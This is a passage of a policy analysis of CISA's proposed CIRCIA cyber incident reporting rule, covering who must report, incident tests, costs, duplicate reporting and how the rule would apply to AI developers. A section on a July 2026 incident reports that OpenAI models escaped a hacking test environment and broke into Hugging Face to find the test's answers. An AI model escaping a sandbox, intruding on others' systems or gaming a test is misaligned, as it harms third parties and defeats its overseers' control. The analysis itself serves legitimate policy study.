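**Dropping the size criterion** would do little to reduce the number of organizations that must report. The criterion accounts for at most 10% of them, and less if some of the large companies also meet a sector-based criterion. CISA considered dropping it in 2024 and concluded that it would then need new criteria for at least five sectors or subsectors, including food and agriculture, commercial facilities, and oil and gas. Those criteria would bring back many of the same companies. Dropping the size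 criterion also wouldn't help the small businesses Swalwell was worried about, because it doesn't apply to them. If CISA wants a much shorter list, it will have to narrow the criteria for defense suppliers and communications companies.

The change would matter more to a large hotel or restaurant chain, which can reasonably complain that an attack on its booking system is unlikely to endanger the country. CISA answers that the attackers may use the same methods against a hospital next, so the report is useful whoever the victim is. That is true, but it would justify collecting reports from almost anyone. CISA accepted that at some point the burden of another report outweighs its value. It was confident that tens of millions of reporting organizations would be past that point, but it could not say where the point was.

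**Covering only critical infrastructure** would follow the law's title more closely. Under the legal definition, a system qualifies only if its loss would have a "debilitating impact." CISA objected that this limit would produce too few reports and that most companies couldn't tell whether they met the definition. The second objection seems stronger to the extent that companies need to know their duties before an attack. A water utility can look up how many people it serves, but it can't easily judge whether its loss would debilitate the nation.

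The National Retail Federation, the hospital group UnityPoint Health and the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association suggested using an existing government list of infrastructure where a cyberattack could be catastrophic. CISA expected its proposed criteria to cover every organization on that list anyway. It also feared that if being on the list brought legal duties, companies would avoid nomination and stop cooperating voluntarily. Because the government revises the list every year, companies also couldn't be sure whether they would have to report the following year.

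**Congress's intent** is harder to settle. Some commenters argued that reports from companies without critical infrastructure fall outside the law's purpose. CISA replied that Congress wrote "in a critical infrastructure sector" when it could have limited the law to critical infrastructure itself, a term that the 2013 directive defines. On the wording alone, CISA has the better argument, but the wording shows only that Congress allowed a broad rule, not that it wanted one covering 316,000 organizations.

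A court might have to decide whether CISA's definition of who must report fits the statute. In June 2024, two months after CISA published the proposal, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. CISA would still have a fairly strong position, because Congress expressly told it to write the definition.

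### Would the rule cover AI companies?

The proposed criteria don't mention AI developers but would cover the largest ones. The answers below are based on the 2024 text, which the final rule may change.

A leading AI developer sells software and online services, which puts it in the information technology sector. Its revenue is far above $47 million, the highest revenue limit for a small business in any industry, so it would meet the size criterion. If it knowingly supplies its models to a federal agency, directly or through a reseller, it would also meet a sector-based criterion. It would have to report serious cyberattacks and ransom payments, but not training runs.

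A new developer could escape the rule. Suppose a lab has 80 employees, $3 billion from investors and no product or revenue. It is below every small-business limit, however much it spends on chips. It has no customers, so it doesn't supply the government. CISA would also cover companies that sell or maintain "critical software", such as programs that control access to data or run with special privileges on a computer, but the definition excludes software that a company uses only for research. This lab could train one of the most capable models in the world, lose the weights to hackers and have no duty under CIRCIA to tell CISA. It would have to report if it took on certain defense work, or if a large technology company controlled it, because the Small Business Administration counts the employees and revenue of affiliated companies.

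**A cloud provider** with a large AI cluster would almost certainly meet the size criterion. Renting out 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly the cluster size in the 2024 Commerce proposal, would earn it about $1.75 billion in a fully booked year at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. It would also be covered if it supplied federal agencies. A much smaller provider without federal customers might still be covered if it maintains its own critical software or runs domain name services, which direct internet traffic to the right addresses.

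**A data-center operator** that leases buildings, power and cooling to other companies is the least certain case. It could belong to the information technology sector or to commercial facilities, which includes office buildings. A large operator would meet the size criterion in either sector. A small one would need to meet a sector-based criterion, and none clearly fits. CISA proposed to cover companies that make, sell or integrate industrial control systems, including building-management systems, but an operator that only uses such a system to cool a server hall would not meet that criterion. Renting floor space to a federal agency may or may not count as providing an IT service.

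CIRCIA would therefore give CISA a partial view of the AI industry, mostly of companies with large revenues. The example of the new lab suggests that to create AI compute reporting, Congress would need to define separately who must report, not just add training runs to the list of things CIRCIA's covered entities must report.

### Where disputes over an AI rule would arise

A rule for reporting very large AI training runs would cover at most 15 companies, by Commerce's 2024 estimate, so it would avoid the objection that restaurants and radio stations have to file reports. CISA's main argument for broad coverage would also mostly not apply, because a single report of such a training run is useful by itself.

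Disputes would concern companies close to the threshold, and they could be harder to settle than under CISA's rule. A hospital chain gains little by arguing over whether it has 1,400 or 1,600 employees, but an AI developer could gain a good deal from keeping a training run secret and would have some control over how it organizes the work.

A developer could spread its training among subsidiaries so that none of them crosses the threshold. CISA's principle that the duty applies to the whole organization would help, but it works best for divisions of one company, because a subsidiary is usually a separate legal person and CISA defined an entity as something with its own legal standing. CISA borrowed the Small Business Administration's rules on affiliates for its size criterion. A compute rule would need a similar provision that adds up the computing operations of all companies under common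 control.

**Fine-tuning other companies' models.** Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and a small company adapts it with another 10^22, one thirty-thousandth as many. If the rule counts only the company's own operations, the company has nothing to report. If the rule counts all the operations that went into the model, the company is above a threshold of 10^26, and so is everyone else who adapts the same model. Thousands of companies and researchers might then have to report, so this is the one case where CISA's problem with the number of reporting organizations could recur.

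The European Commission faced a similar problem in its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI. As a rule of thumb, it treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. This exempts nearly everyone who makes small changes, but it would also exempt a company that used little compute to remove a model's safeguards.

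**Cloud customers.** When a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the developer knows what it is training, and the provider knows where the machines are and how long they have run. The Commerce proposal had separate triggers for training runs and for clusters, so in many cases both companies would have reported. But a cluster with 30% of the speed that triggers cluster reporting could complete a reportable training run in a little over three months, assuming it ran at 40% of its theoretical maximum speed. The provider would not have to report the cluster, and the government would depend on the customer to report the run.

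CISA proposed that when an attack spreads from a cloud provider to its customers, every covered entity that is seriously affected must report, though customers could authorize the provider to report for them. The same approach could work for training runs, and would be especially useful when the customer is a foreign developer, but only if the provider knows what its customers are doing. Fein and colleagues noted that CISA has not made clear whether CIRCIA would apply to organizations outside the United States. An AI rule would need to specify this from the start.

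A company can grow past a reporting threshold during an attack, and a training run can cross one by lasting longer than planned. CISA proposed that an organization must report an attack if it was a covered entity at any time during the attack, even if it no longer is when it discovers the attack. An AI rule could likewise require a developer to report as soon as it expects a run to cross the threshold, even if it didn't expect this at the start.

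The most serious problem with a fixed compute threshold is that more efficient training could quickly bring capable models below it. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. Its developer would then not have to report, even though the model would be just as capable. A dollar threshold, like the $100 million test in the AI Kill Switch Act, has a similar weakness because better methods and cheaper chips both reduce the cost of reaching a given capability.

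An agency could respond by lowering the threshold, which would bring in smaller companies and revive the argument about how broad the rule should be. CISA's record gives mixed evidence of whether it would do this. It preferred broad coverage and has not yet agreed to narrow it, but it also left out more than 99% of the organizations that Congress would have let it cover, including most of the country's roughly 150,000 water and wastewater systems.

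CISA responded to critics who said that size is a poor measure of importance by adding criteria that apply regardless of size. An AI rule could do the same by combining a compute threshold with a test for dangerous capabilities. However, a developer might not know before training whether its model would meet the test, a difficulty similar to the one CISA raised about the definition of critical infrastructure.

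The government could also name the companies that must report. CISA rejected a list for cyber incidents partly because it would have to notify companies whenever the list changed, but notifying 15 or 20 AI developers would be easy. CISA's concern that a list could discourage voluntary cooperation would still apply. A developer might share less with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, if it thought the test results could put it on the list.

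## What must be reported, how fast and at what cost

A company that knows it is a covered entity still has to decide, probably in the middle of an attack, whether the attack is serious enough to report. If so, it has to report the attack and preserve the evidence. In its 2024 proposal, CISA estimated that the rule would cost industry $1.4 billion and the government $1.2 billion between 2023 and 2033. The details below also come from that proposal.

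### Which incidents count

Under the proposed rule, a company must report an incident that leads to any one of these:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means that someone can read, alter or block the company's information or systems without permission;
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations, such as a greater risk that a water plant will release a hazardous chemical;
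- a disruption of its ability to do business, as when a hospital can't operate because ransomware has hit the company that keeps its medical records;
- unauthorized access to its systems or private data through a compromised cloud host, another outside service provider or a tampered product such as a software update.

An incident must cause actual harm to be reportable. If a firewall stops the attack or staff ignore a phishing email, the company has nothing to report, because Congress excluded incidents that only threaten to cause harm. A criminal's threat to disrupt a system is also excluded, but a company that pays to prevent the disruption must report the payment. The rule also exempts lawful government activity, such as a search under a warrant, and incidents that someone causes in good faith while doing what the system's owner asked, such as a security test that goes wrong.

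Some commenters wanted CISA to limit reporting to attacks on critical systems. CISA refused, partly because every company would then have to work out in advance which of its systems were critical. It also declined to list particular attack methods, since a list would miss new ones. Both decisions make sense, but they make reporting depend heavily on how companies read the words "substantial" and "serious", which CISA explained with examples instead of numbers. A public website that is down for a few minutes usually wouldn't count, while a service that customers can't reach for "an extended period of time" would. Companies have to judge anything in between themselves.

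CISA set the lowest reporting threshold for break-ins through a supplier. A company must report such a break-in even if it finds no sign that the intruders took anything. CISA wants to see how far such an attack has spread, and it couldn't if most victims decided their own damage was too small to report. But one attack could produce a flood of reports. As many as 18,000 organizations downloaded the compromised SolarWinds update in 2020.

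CISA drew all four tests from minimum requirements in the statute. It can make the tests harder to meet, but not easier, so it can respond to critics by requiring fewer reports but can't use the final rule to require reports of near misses.

### From the first report to the last update

The 72-hour clock starts when a company reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred. CISA expects the company to need some preliminary analysis to reach that belief, but usually "hours, not days", and expects technical staff rather than executives to make the judgment. The company doesn't need to know the cause. It has to report if an important system has failed and it reasonably believes that someone may have caused the failure without authority. It doesn't have to report if it establishes for certain that the cause was innocent.

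The report has to identify the company and a contact person and then describe:

- the affected systems, what they do and where they are;
- when the attack began, when the company detected it and how it affected operations;
- the weaknesses that the attackers exploited and the defenses in place at the time;
- the attackers' methods and the technical traces they left, with a copy of any malicious software the company has;
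- the kinds of information they reached and anything that might identify them;
- what the company has done in response.

Congress put most of this list in the statute. CISA added some items, such as technical traces, because the law also requires it to warn other organizations, and it can't write useful warnings without those details. A ransom report must include the date and amount of the payment and the instructions for making it. A company that pays within the first 72 hours may cover the attack and the payment in one report.

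Companies would file every kind of report through one web form, which would show them only the questions that apply to them. CISA plans to take reports by telephone as a backup. It rejected email because senders could leave out required answers and intruders might be reading the victim's messages. It may later let companies' computers file reports automatically, but first wants to know how many reports it will get.

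The company must send any supplemental report promptly, or within 24 hours if it has paid a ransom since the first report. The duty ends when the company tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved.

The company must also preserve relevant records, such as system logs, messages from the attackers and forensic reports, for at least two years after its last required report. It doesn't have to create records it never had. Investigators often need old logs to work out how an attack happened, and companies routinely delete them.

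### What the cost estimates hide

CISA expected 210,525 reports over the 11 years. Its cost totals work out to an average of about $4,400 per covered entity for industry and $5,700 per report for the government. These averages are not good guides to what a particular company would pay or what one more report would cost the government.

Few companies would pay close to $4,400. Over the whole period, covered entities would file only two reports for every three entities, so at least a third would never file one. Those entities would pay mainly to read the rule and work out what it requires, which is the largest industry cost in CISA's estimate. Companies that suffer an attack would also pay to preserve records and write reports, the next two largest costs.

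The average divides the $1.4 billion among covered entities only, but that total also appears to include the time of the 13 million organizations that would only have to check that the rule doesn't cover them. If each spent half an hour at $80 an hour, they would account for about $520 million, more than a third of the total, and the average for covered entities would fall to about $2,800. The half hour and the $80 are illustrative assumptions.

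The $5,700 per report mostly reflects fixed costs. The government has to build the system and hire analysts however many reports arrive, and CISA's estimate includes spending from 2023, before anyone could file. Halving the number of reports would therefore save much less than half the money, and the cost per report would rise.

The two totals add up to $2.6 billion, or about $12,350 per report. The rule would pay for itself if it prevented at least that much damage per report. This seems achievable, since one early warning that stops a ransomware attack on a hospital could save millions, but CISA's summary of the proposal describes the benefits without quantifying them. Whether they materialize will depend on how quickly CISA turns reports into warnings, which the number of reports doesn't measure.

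### Complaints about burden

If reporting had started in 2026, as the original timetable implied, CISA's estimate would have meant about 26,000 reports a year, or 72 a day. At the June 2026 town halls, several speakers predicted that the broad definition of an incident would flood the agency with low-value information. CISA had argued in 2024 that its tests already excluded routine and minor incidents, and at the town halls it did not commit to changing those tests.

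The critics are probably right on this point. Reporting a trivial incident takes a company a few hours, while failing to report a serious one risks enforcement, so lawyers will tend to advise reporting in doubtful cases. CISA itself advises companies that are unsure to report or to call and ask. Numerical limits, such as a minimum number of hours without service, would reduce doubtful cases but would also miss some short, dangerous attacks.

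Speakers also objected to providing so much detail within 72 hours. According to Fein and colleagues, CISA replied that a company with limited information can send what it has and add the rest in a supplemental report. The statute supports this, because it requires each item only "to the extent applicable and available." Even so, the people filling in the form are often the ones trying to get the attackers out. CISA could ask for a few basic facts within 72 hours and set a later deadline for the rest.

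The complaint about security is more serious. One database would hold thousands of reports describing companies' systems, their defenses and weaknesses they may not have repaired yet. The attackers in each case already know about the weakness they used, but other criminals and foreign governments may not, and other companies may have the same one. CISA is an obvious target, and in January 2024 hackers broke into one of its systems that held security information on chemical facilities. Fein and colleagues reported that the agency acknowledged the concern and was willing to hear how it could ask for less information. It could, for example, let companies withhold the most sensitive details until they have fixed the problem, although it would then be slower to warn others with the same weakness.

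While the rule is pending, CISA has been improving its voluntary reporting form. In August 2024 it moved the form to a new online portal. CISA (2024) says organizations can use the portal to save a report, update it later and share it with colleagues or clients. CISA will need the same functions under CIRCIA for supplemental reports and for reports that a law firm or security company files on a victim's behalf.

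On 9 November 2026 CISA announced a revised cyber incident form. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* that it has fewer duplicate questions and should help analysts decide which reports to deal with first. Mascellino reported that the form asks whether an incident involved malicious software, hacking, an insider or deception, and that it describes attackers' behavior using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attackers' methods. When two victims use the same terms, analysts can more easily see that the same group may have attacked both.

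Better sorting would make a large number of low-value reports less of a problem. But the more detailed questions may not save victims time, and the revision doesn't address the danger of keeping the answers in one place. CISA's announcement didn't mention CIRCIA, so it's unclear whether companies will see the same questions under the final rule.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) identified one of them as GPT-5.6 Sol and another as a more capable research prototype that it had never intended to release. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

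If Hugging Face is a covered entity, the proposed rule would almost certainly have required it to report the intrusion into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said the intruder moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. CISA's explanation of a substantial loss of confidentiality includes even brief access to privileged credentials. It wouldn't matter that the intruder was an AI system, because the proposed definition depends on the incident's effect and whether the intruder had authority.

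The exemption for good-faith testing wouldn't help. OpenAI had authorized a test, but Hugging Face hadn't asked anyone to break into its systems.

The company published its disclosure on Thursday 16 July and said it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. If it formed a reasonable belief on the Monday, its CIRCIA report would have been due that Thursday. By then it knew roughly what the intruder had reached and had closed the way in. It didn't yet know which model was responsible or whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

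On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, which would have been substantial new information and a reason for a supplemental report. A week later OpenAI added that the models had also used accounts on four other services, and Hugging Face published a 23-page report, which Fortune (2026) covered on 29 July. These disclosures would probably have required another supplement. The main facts took 12 days to emerge, so CISA's system of an early report followed by updates would have suited this incident well.

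**OpenAI's reporting obligations** are less clear. It is large enough to be a covered entity, but covered entities have to report only incidents they experience themselves, so OpenAI would not have to report the damage to Hugging Face. CISA wrote that a service provider doesn't have to report just because an attack on its own systems has harmed its customers. The same reasoning would apply to a developer whose model harms a company that isn't even its customer.

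OpenAI might owe a report as a victim of its own models, which exploited an unknown flaw in software on its network and gained access they weren't supposed to have. OpenAI could answer that it had ordered the test, and CISA's examples of exempt incidents include an authorized security test that accidentally causes harm. CISA could reply that OpenAI asked the models to solve a set of hacking problems, not to break into its research network. The exemption also requires an "entity" acting in good faith. A model isn't an entity under CISA's definition, although OpenAI's staff could be said to have acted through the model. CISA wrote the proposal with human testers in mind, and the exemption can defensibly be read either way.

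So OpenAI, which knew which models were involved, what they had been told to do and which safeguards were off, might have had no duty to tell CISA any of it. It published much of this anyway, and CIRCIA protects voluntary reports too. But a developer that disclosed less could have left the victim to report an attack by an AI system the victim couldn't identify.

California's AI law doesn't clearly fill this gap. It makes a loss of control over a model reportable if it causes death or injury, and there is no sign that this incident did. A federal rule could require a developer to report when it reasonably believes that its model has entered someone else's systems without permission. The report would be like CIRCIA's, with a similar deadline, but the developer would have to file one as well as the victim.

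### A report on a training run

The government would have learned about OpenAI's research prototype from an incident report only after the prototype had escaped. It could have learned about the model during training from an activity report, if the training run was above the compute threshold. The duty to file an activity report would apply even though OpenAI never planned to release the model, because training, not release, would trigger it.

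Suppose Congress requires a report on any training run of more than 10^26 operations, and a developer plans one of 3 × 10^26. Its cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips performs about 4 × 10^19 operations per second in practice, so the run would take about 87 days. If it starts on 1 March 2027, it will end around 27 May.

The reporting deadline needs to be counted from an event whose date the developer can't easily change. A company can always say that it hasn't yet decided to train a model, so a deadline counted from that decision would be hard to enforce. The start of the training run is easier to verify from electricity use and computer logs. But if developers had to report only once a run passed 10^26 operations, the government wouldn't learn of this one until about 30 March, when it was a third complete. A better rule might require a report 30 days before the planned start, which in this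 example means by 30 January.

Quarterly reports, which the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, could miss a run of this length. If a developer decided on the run on 16 April, the day after one report was due, and started it on 17 April, it would end on 13 July, two days before the next report was due. This would be rare, because developers usually plan such large runs months ahead, but requiring a report for each run would avoid the problem.

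The table shows what a developer could report at each stage. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Stage | What the developer knows | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the start | Planned compute and dates, location and owner of the chips, security measures, planned safety tests | First report |
| During the run | Compute used so far, interruptions, early test results | Update if the plan changes substantially |
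| Within 30 days of the end | Total compute, who holds the weights, results of the first full tests | Completion report |
| Later | Further training, new test results, transfer or release of the weights | Update for each major change |

The first report would contain the least information about what the model can do, which is the most important thing to know. So the completion report would probably be more useful for judging danger, and the first report more useful for knowing when to expect the completion report and whom to ask.

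CIRCIA's phrase "substantial new or different information" would be too vague a trigger for updates, because training plans change all the time. A rule could require an update when planned compute rises by more than 25%, when the work moves to another site, when another company receives the weights, or when tests find a dangerous ability that the developer hadn't expected. It should also require one when a run is canceled, so that officials don't keep waiting for results.

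Several parts of CIRCIA would carry over to AI, including staged reports. These suit training runs because the facts emerge over time, as they did in July. A developer could report its plans at the start and correct them later, without having to predict everything.

One web form would work for both kinds of AI report, with different questions for a planned run and for a model that has entered someone else's systems. Commerce wanted developers to notify it by email, but CISA's objections to email apply even more strongly to information this valuable to competitors and foreign spies. With perhaps 15 developers reporting, the government wouldn't need much automatic sorting, and officials could discuss the answers with each company.

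**Record preservation** would let investigators check a report against training logs and test results. An AI rule would need to go further than CIRCIA and require developers to create some records, since nobody can verify a compute figure that the developer never measured. It might also require a developer to keep a model that has caused an incident, because deleting the model would remove some of the best evidence. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its prototype and restricted access to it, which makes the model harder to misuse while leaving it available for study.

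CIRCIA's impact tests and 72-hour deadline wouldn't carry over to routine training reports, because there is no harm to measure and no sudden event to count from. They could still apply to incidents during a training run, such as theft of the model's weights, which shouldn't wait for the completion report.

CISA's cost figures are also a poor guide to AI reporting, which would cost far less in total but far more per company. CIRCIA would cost industry about $127 million a year, averaged over CISA's 11-year period, or about $400 for each covered entity. Commerce estimated in 2024 that its own AI reporting plan would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. At an assumed $100 an hour, that comes to about $500,000, or $33,000 for each of 15 companies. A developer that could afford the run in the example would already have chips worth billions of dollars at its disposal, so $33,000 a year would be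 a weak reason to exempt it.

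## Duplicate reports to several agencies

CISA's cost estimates cover only the reports that companies would send to CISA, but many companies would have to report the same attack to other agencies. Congress foresaw this and put three remedies in CIRCIA: a council of agencies to align their rules, a requirement that other agencies forward reports to CISA, and an exemption for companies that have to send a similar report to another agency. So far, none of these appears to have saved any company from filing a report.

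### Conflicting definitions and deadlines

In September 2023 DHS counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, according to Federal News Network. Proposed rules brought the total to 52, as the law firm Wiley Rein noted in *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023). GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) found 48 such regulations from 27 agencies in July 2026. DHS and GAO used different methods, so their counts don't show that the number has grown, but there is no sign that it has fallen much.

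Fifteen of the 48 apply to financial services. At a GAO panel in July 2026, a few participants from that sector described three deadlines for a single incident: 72 hours for the credit union regulator, 24 to 72 hours under the proposed CIRCIA rule, and four business days for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Each rule has its own definition of a reportable incident, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), an account of the panel by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber.

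Power companies have a similar problem. They report some incidents under a grid reliability standard and others on an Energy Department form with a different threshold. However, they can already use the department's form for both kinds of report.

GAO has held three of these panels since May 2025. At the second, in September 2025, industry representatives described "redundant work and conflicts", Cybersecurity Dive reported, but they also told GAO that the proposed CIRCIA rule could help streamline other regulations. At the third, most participants named either the CIRCIA rule or the SEC's rules as conflicting with their own sector's requirements.

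The third panel had only six members, and GAO chose them from organizations that had already commented on the CIRCIA proposal or on harmonization (aligning agencies' reporting duties so that one report can satisfy several agencies). The panels are therefore better evidence of where the rules conflict than of how much the conflicts cost.

### The Cyber Incident Reporting Council

The DHS-led Cyber Incident Reporting Council first met in July 2022 and has members from more than 30 departments and agencies. Its work led to a report that DHS sent to Congress on 19 September 2023, eight months late. Officials told GAO that clearing the text with other agencies had taken longer than expected.

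The report recommended a model definition of a reportable incident, model deadlines and a common form. *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2023) described these proposals as detailed. The report made eight recommendations and three proposals for legislation, including one for Congress to remove legal barriers to harmonization. According to GAO, DHS had not reported the status of the recommendations as of May 2026.

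The council can't make agencies adopt them. CIRCIA directs it to "coordinate, deconflict, and harmonize" federal reporting requirements, but under the next provision in govinfo's official text of *Title 6—Domestic Security*, this gives no federal body additional regulatory authority. Another provision preserves every agency's existing power to regulate cybersecurity. If the SEC prefers its own definition and deadline, DHS can only try to persuade it. Wiley Rein pointed out in *GAO Confirms Cyber Reporting Burdens as CIRCIA Rules Loom* that CIRCIA also didn't require any agency to remove or reduce its rules.

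Giving the council more power would not remove every duplicate, because agencies want reports for different reasons. The SEC wants investors to learn about serious incidents, so companies report to it publicly. CISA wants technical details quickly and in confidence, so one document can't serve both agencies. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that policymakers need to tie reporting to its public purposes before they can harmonize it.

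Other federal efforts have also stalled. A voluntary forum of cybersecurity regulators has been inactive since late 2024, and the administration paused harmonization work under a 2024 presidential memorandum while reviewing it. In March 2026 the White House promised in a cyber strategy to streamline regulation, but by July it had not released a plan to implement the strategy.

Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, leads federal harmonization work, but by June 2026 his office had not answered questions that GAO first sent in September 2025. He later gave an assurance that CIRCIA would harmonize incident reporting, Federal News Network reported. He may still be right, but the evidence would have to come from the final rule and signed agreements between agencies.

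### Forwarding reports to CISA

Once the final rule takes effect, any federal agency that receives a cyber incident report from a company or other organization will have to pass it to CISA within 24 hours. CISA will also have 24 hours to share the reports it receives with other appropriate agencies.

Forwarding should help the government see more attacks, but it doesn't reduce a company's paperwork. Unless the exemption applies, a bank that reports to its regulator would still have to report to CISA, even though CISA would receive a copy of that report a day later.

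### The exemption for substantially similar reports

A company doesn't have to report to CISA if the law or a contract already requires it to give another federal agency substantially similar information within a substantially similar time. The exemption applies only if that agency has signed an agreement with CISA and set up a way to share the reports. Any later update has to meet the same conditions, or the company must send it to CISA separately.

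Under the law's timing condition, agencies with these agreements must get reports to CISA by CIRCIA's own deadlines, so the time they take to forward a report counts toward the deadline. If another agency gives companies 72 hours to report and then takes 24 hours to forward the report, CISA receives it after 96 hours, a day late. An agency that needs the full 24 hours would have to require reports within 48 hours.

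Some existing rules are fast enough but require too little information. Federal bank regulators require notice of a serious incident within 36 hours, so CISA could have it within 60 hours. But they don't prescribe what the notice must contain, and a short notice that something has gone wrong is unlikely to count as substantially similar to a CIRCIA report. The SEC's rule is too slow, and the public filings made under it usually contain little technical detail.

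CISA did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify in its 2024 proposal. Fein and colleagues reported that speakers at the June 2026 town halls asked for exemptions based on health privacy and SEC rules, among others. CISA promised to coordinate with other agencies but didn't commit to revisiting the "substantially similar" standard. Fein and colleagues concluded that harmonization in the final rule could be limited. CIRCIA requires agencies to publish their agreements as far as practicable, but CISA does not appear to have published any.

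CIRCIA also allows the reverse arrangement, in which another regulator accepts a report to CISA as meeting its own requirement. This could save companies just as much work, but it too requires each regulator to agree.

### What frontier developers already have to report

Developers of the most advanced AI models face a smaller version of the same problem. As of early December 2026, three laws require them, or soon will, to report safety incidents:

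- **California:** Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
- **New York:** The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended in 2026, gives large developers 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred. They will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.
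- **European Union:** The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". A voluntary code that most leading developers have signed sets limits of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The definitions of a reportable incident differ, as do the deadlines. Under the EU code, the theft of a model's weights must be reported within five days even if nobody is hurt. California requires a report of such a theft only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. But California also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, even if no harm follows.

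### One theft of model weights, six reports

Suppose that on the morning of Wednesday 3 March 2027, a large, publicly traded developer learns that hackers have stolen the weights of its best model and used the model to disable hospital computers in Ohio and Belgium. A patient in Ohio has been injured, and other patients are still in danger. Suppose also that CISA's rule is in force by then with its 2024 definitions, and that the developer decides the same day that the theft matters to investors.

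| Due | Recipient | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 March | Police or another suitable authority, under California law | 24 hours |
| Saturday 6 March | CISA | 72 hours |
| Saturday 6 March | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Monday 8 March | EU AI Office | 5 days |
| Tuesday 9 March | SEC, in a public filing | 4 business days |
| Thursday 18 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |

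If the attack did serious and irreversible damage to the Belgian hospital's operations, the EU report would be due on Friday 5 March. The Ohio hospital would probably have to file its own report with CISA.

CIRCIA's three remedies would not remove any of the six reports. The exemption covers only reports to other federal agencies, so the reports to California, New York and Brussels can't qualify. The SEC filing is federal, but it would arrive too late and probably contain too little information.

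If Congress added a federal AI incident report, also due within 72 hours, the developer would have to file a seventh report unless the new law said otherwise. If the new report went to CISA, one form could cover both federal duties by adding questions about the model and its safeguards. If it went to another department, that department would have to forward it to CISA, because the theft is a cyber incident. But the developer would still have to report to CISA separately until the two agencies signed an agreement.

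Filing seven reports would not be much of a burden for a large AI developer. Pearl (2026) argued in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency* that AI-driven compliance has made fixing inefficient cyber regulation less important than ever. AI developers are especially well placed to use such tools, and a model could easily turn one account of the theft into seven forms.

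The facts would also change during those two weeks, which is the harder problem. A developer might tell CISA on Saturday that the hackers took one model and discover on Tuesday that they took two. It would then have to correct several earlier reports under different rules, and a recipient that missed the correction could act on the wrong facts. Lawyers would also check every version for contradictions, which could make the first reports slower and vaguer. AI tools can help keep the versions consistent, but they can't settle which agency is in charge.

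### What a statute would need for one report to suffice

Duplicate reporting is easiest to fix among federal agencies, because Congress can give them orders. It could name one agency to receive reports and require the others to accept that agency's copy from a fixed date, whether or not they had signed an agreement. An agency that needed more information could ask the developer follow-up questions. CIRCIA instead made its exemption from duplicate reporting depend on agencies signing agreements, and set no deadline for signing. The SEC would probably have to remain an exception, since a confidential report can't inform investors.

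**State duties** could end if Congress preempted them with a federal law, or if states accepted a federal report in place of their own. California's law already allows the second. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law that is meant to address catastrophic AI risk and whose incident reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that tells the office it will follow that law can then comply by reporting only to the federal government. CIRCIA probably wouldn't qualify, because it deals with cyberattacks in general, but a federal AI statute could.

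Recognition is slower, because each state has to agree, but it gives Congress a reason to match the states' standards. Preemption works everywhere at once but could lower those standards. It could also leave a gap in reporting if it takes effect too early. If Congress had ended state duties on the day it passed a law like CIRCIA, nobody would have had to report to either level of government for more than four and a half years. A preemption clause should therefore take effect only when companies have to file federal reports. Congress could also require the federal recipient to send copies to the affected states within 24 hours, so that they still get the information without a separate report.

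The EU would have to agree to accept an American report, since Congress can't override European law. Without that agreement, a federal statute could at most let developers send the same document to both the US and the EU. That would require matching deadlines, and a report filed at the American 72-hour deadline would miss the EU code's two-day limit for the worst disruptions. A short notice within 24 hours, followed by a fuller report, would meet every deadline in the example. The federal definition of an incident would also have to cover everything the other laws cover, or developers would still need to check each law.

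Training-run reports would overlap with fewer existing duties. California's law doesn't require developers to report training runs as such. The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations. A developer that sells its models in Europe would therefore already have to notify the Commission of any general-purpose model above a US threshold of 10^26. Congress could let developers submit a copy of that notice as part of the federal report, but it would need to require other details separately, such as where the chips are and how the weights are secured.

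## Protections for those who report and penalties for those who do not

A company that reports a cyberattack tells the government where its defenses failed. Customers could use that account in a lawsuit, journalists could ask for a copy, and a regulator could treat it as an admission of fault. Congress tried to remove these risks in section 681e of the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, which limits what anyone can do with a CIRCIA report. Section 681d covers companies that don't report, and it sets no fines.

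### What section 681e protects

Federal agencies may use the information in a report only for these purposes:

- protecting computer systems, and identifying threats and weaknesses;
- responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm;
- protecting a child from a serious threat;
- preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes that arise from the reported incident, and certain others such as identity theft, espionage and theft of trade secrets.

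The last purpose lets the FBI use a victim's report to pursue the hackers. In its 2024 proposal, CISA interpreted this purpose broadly to include related attacks in the same campaign.

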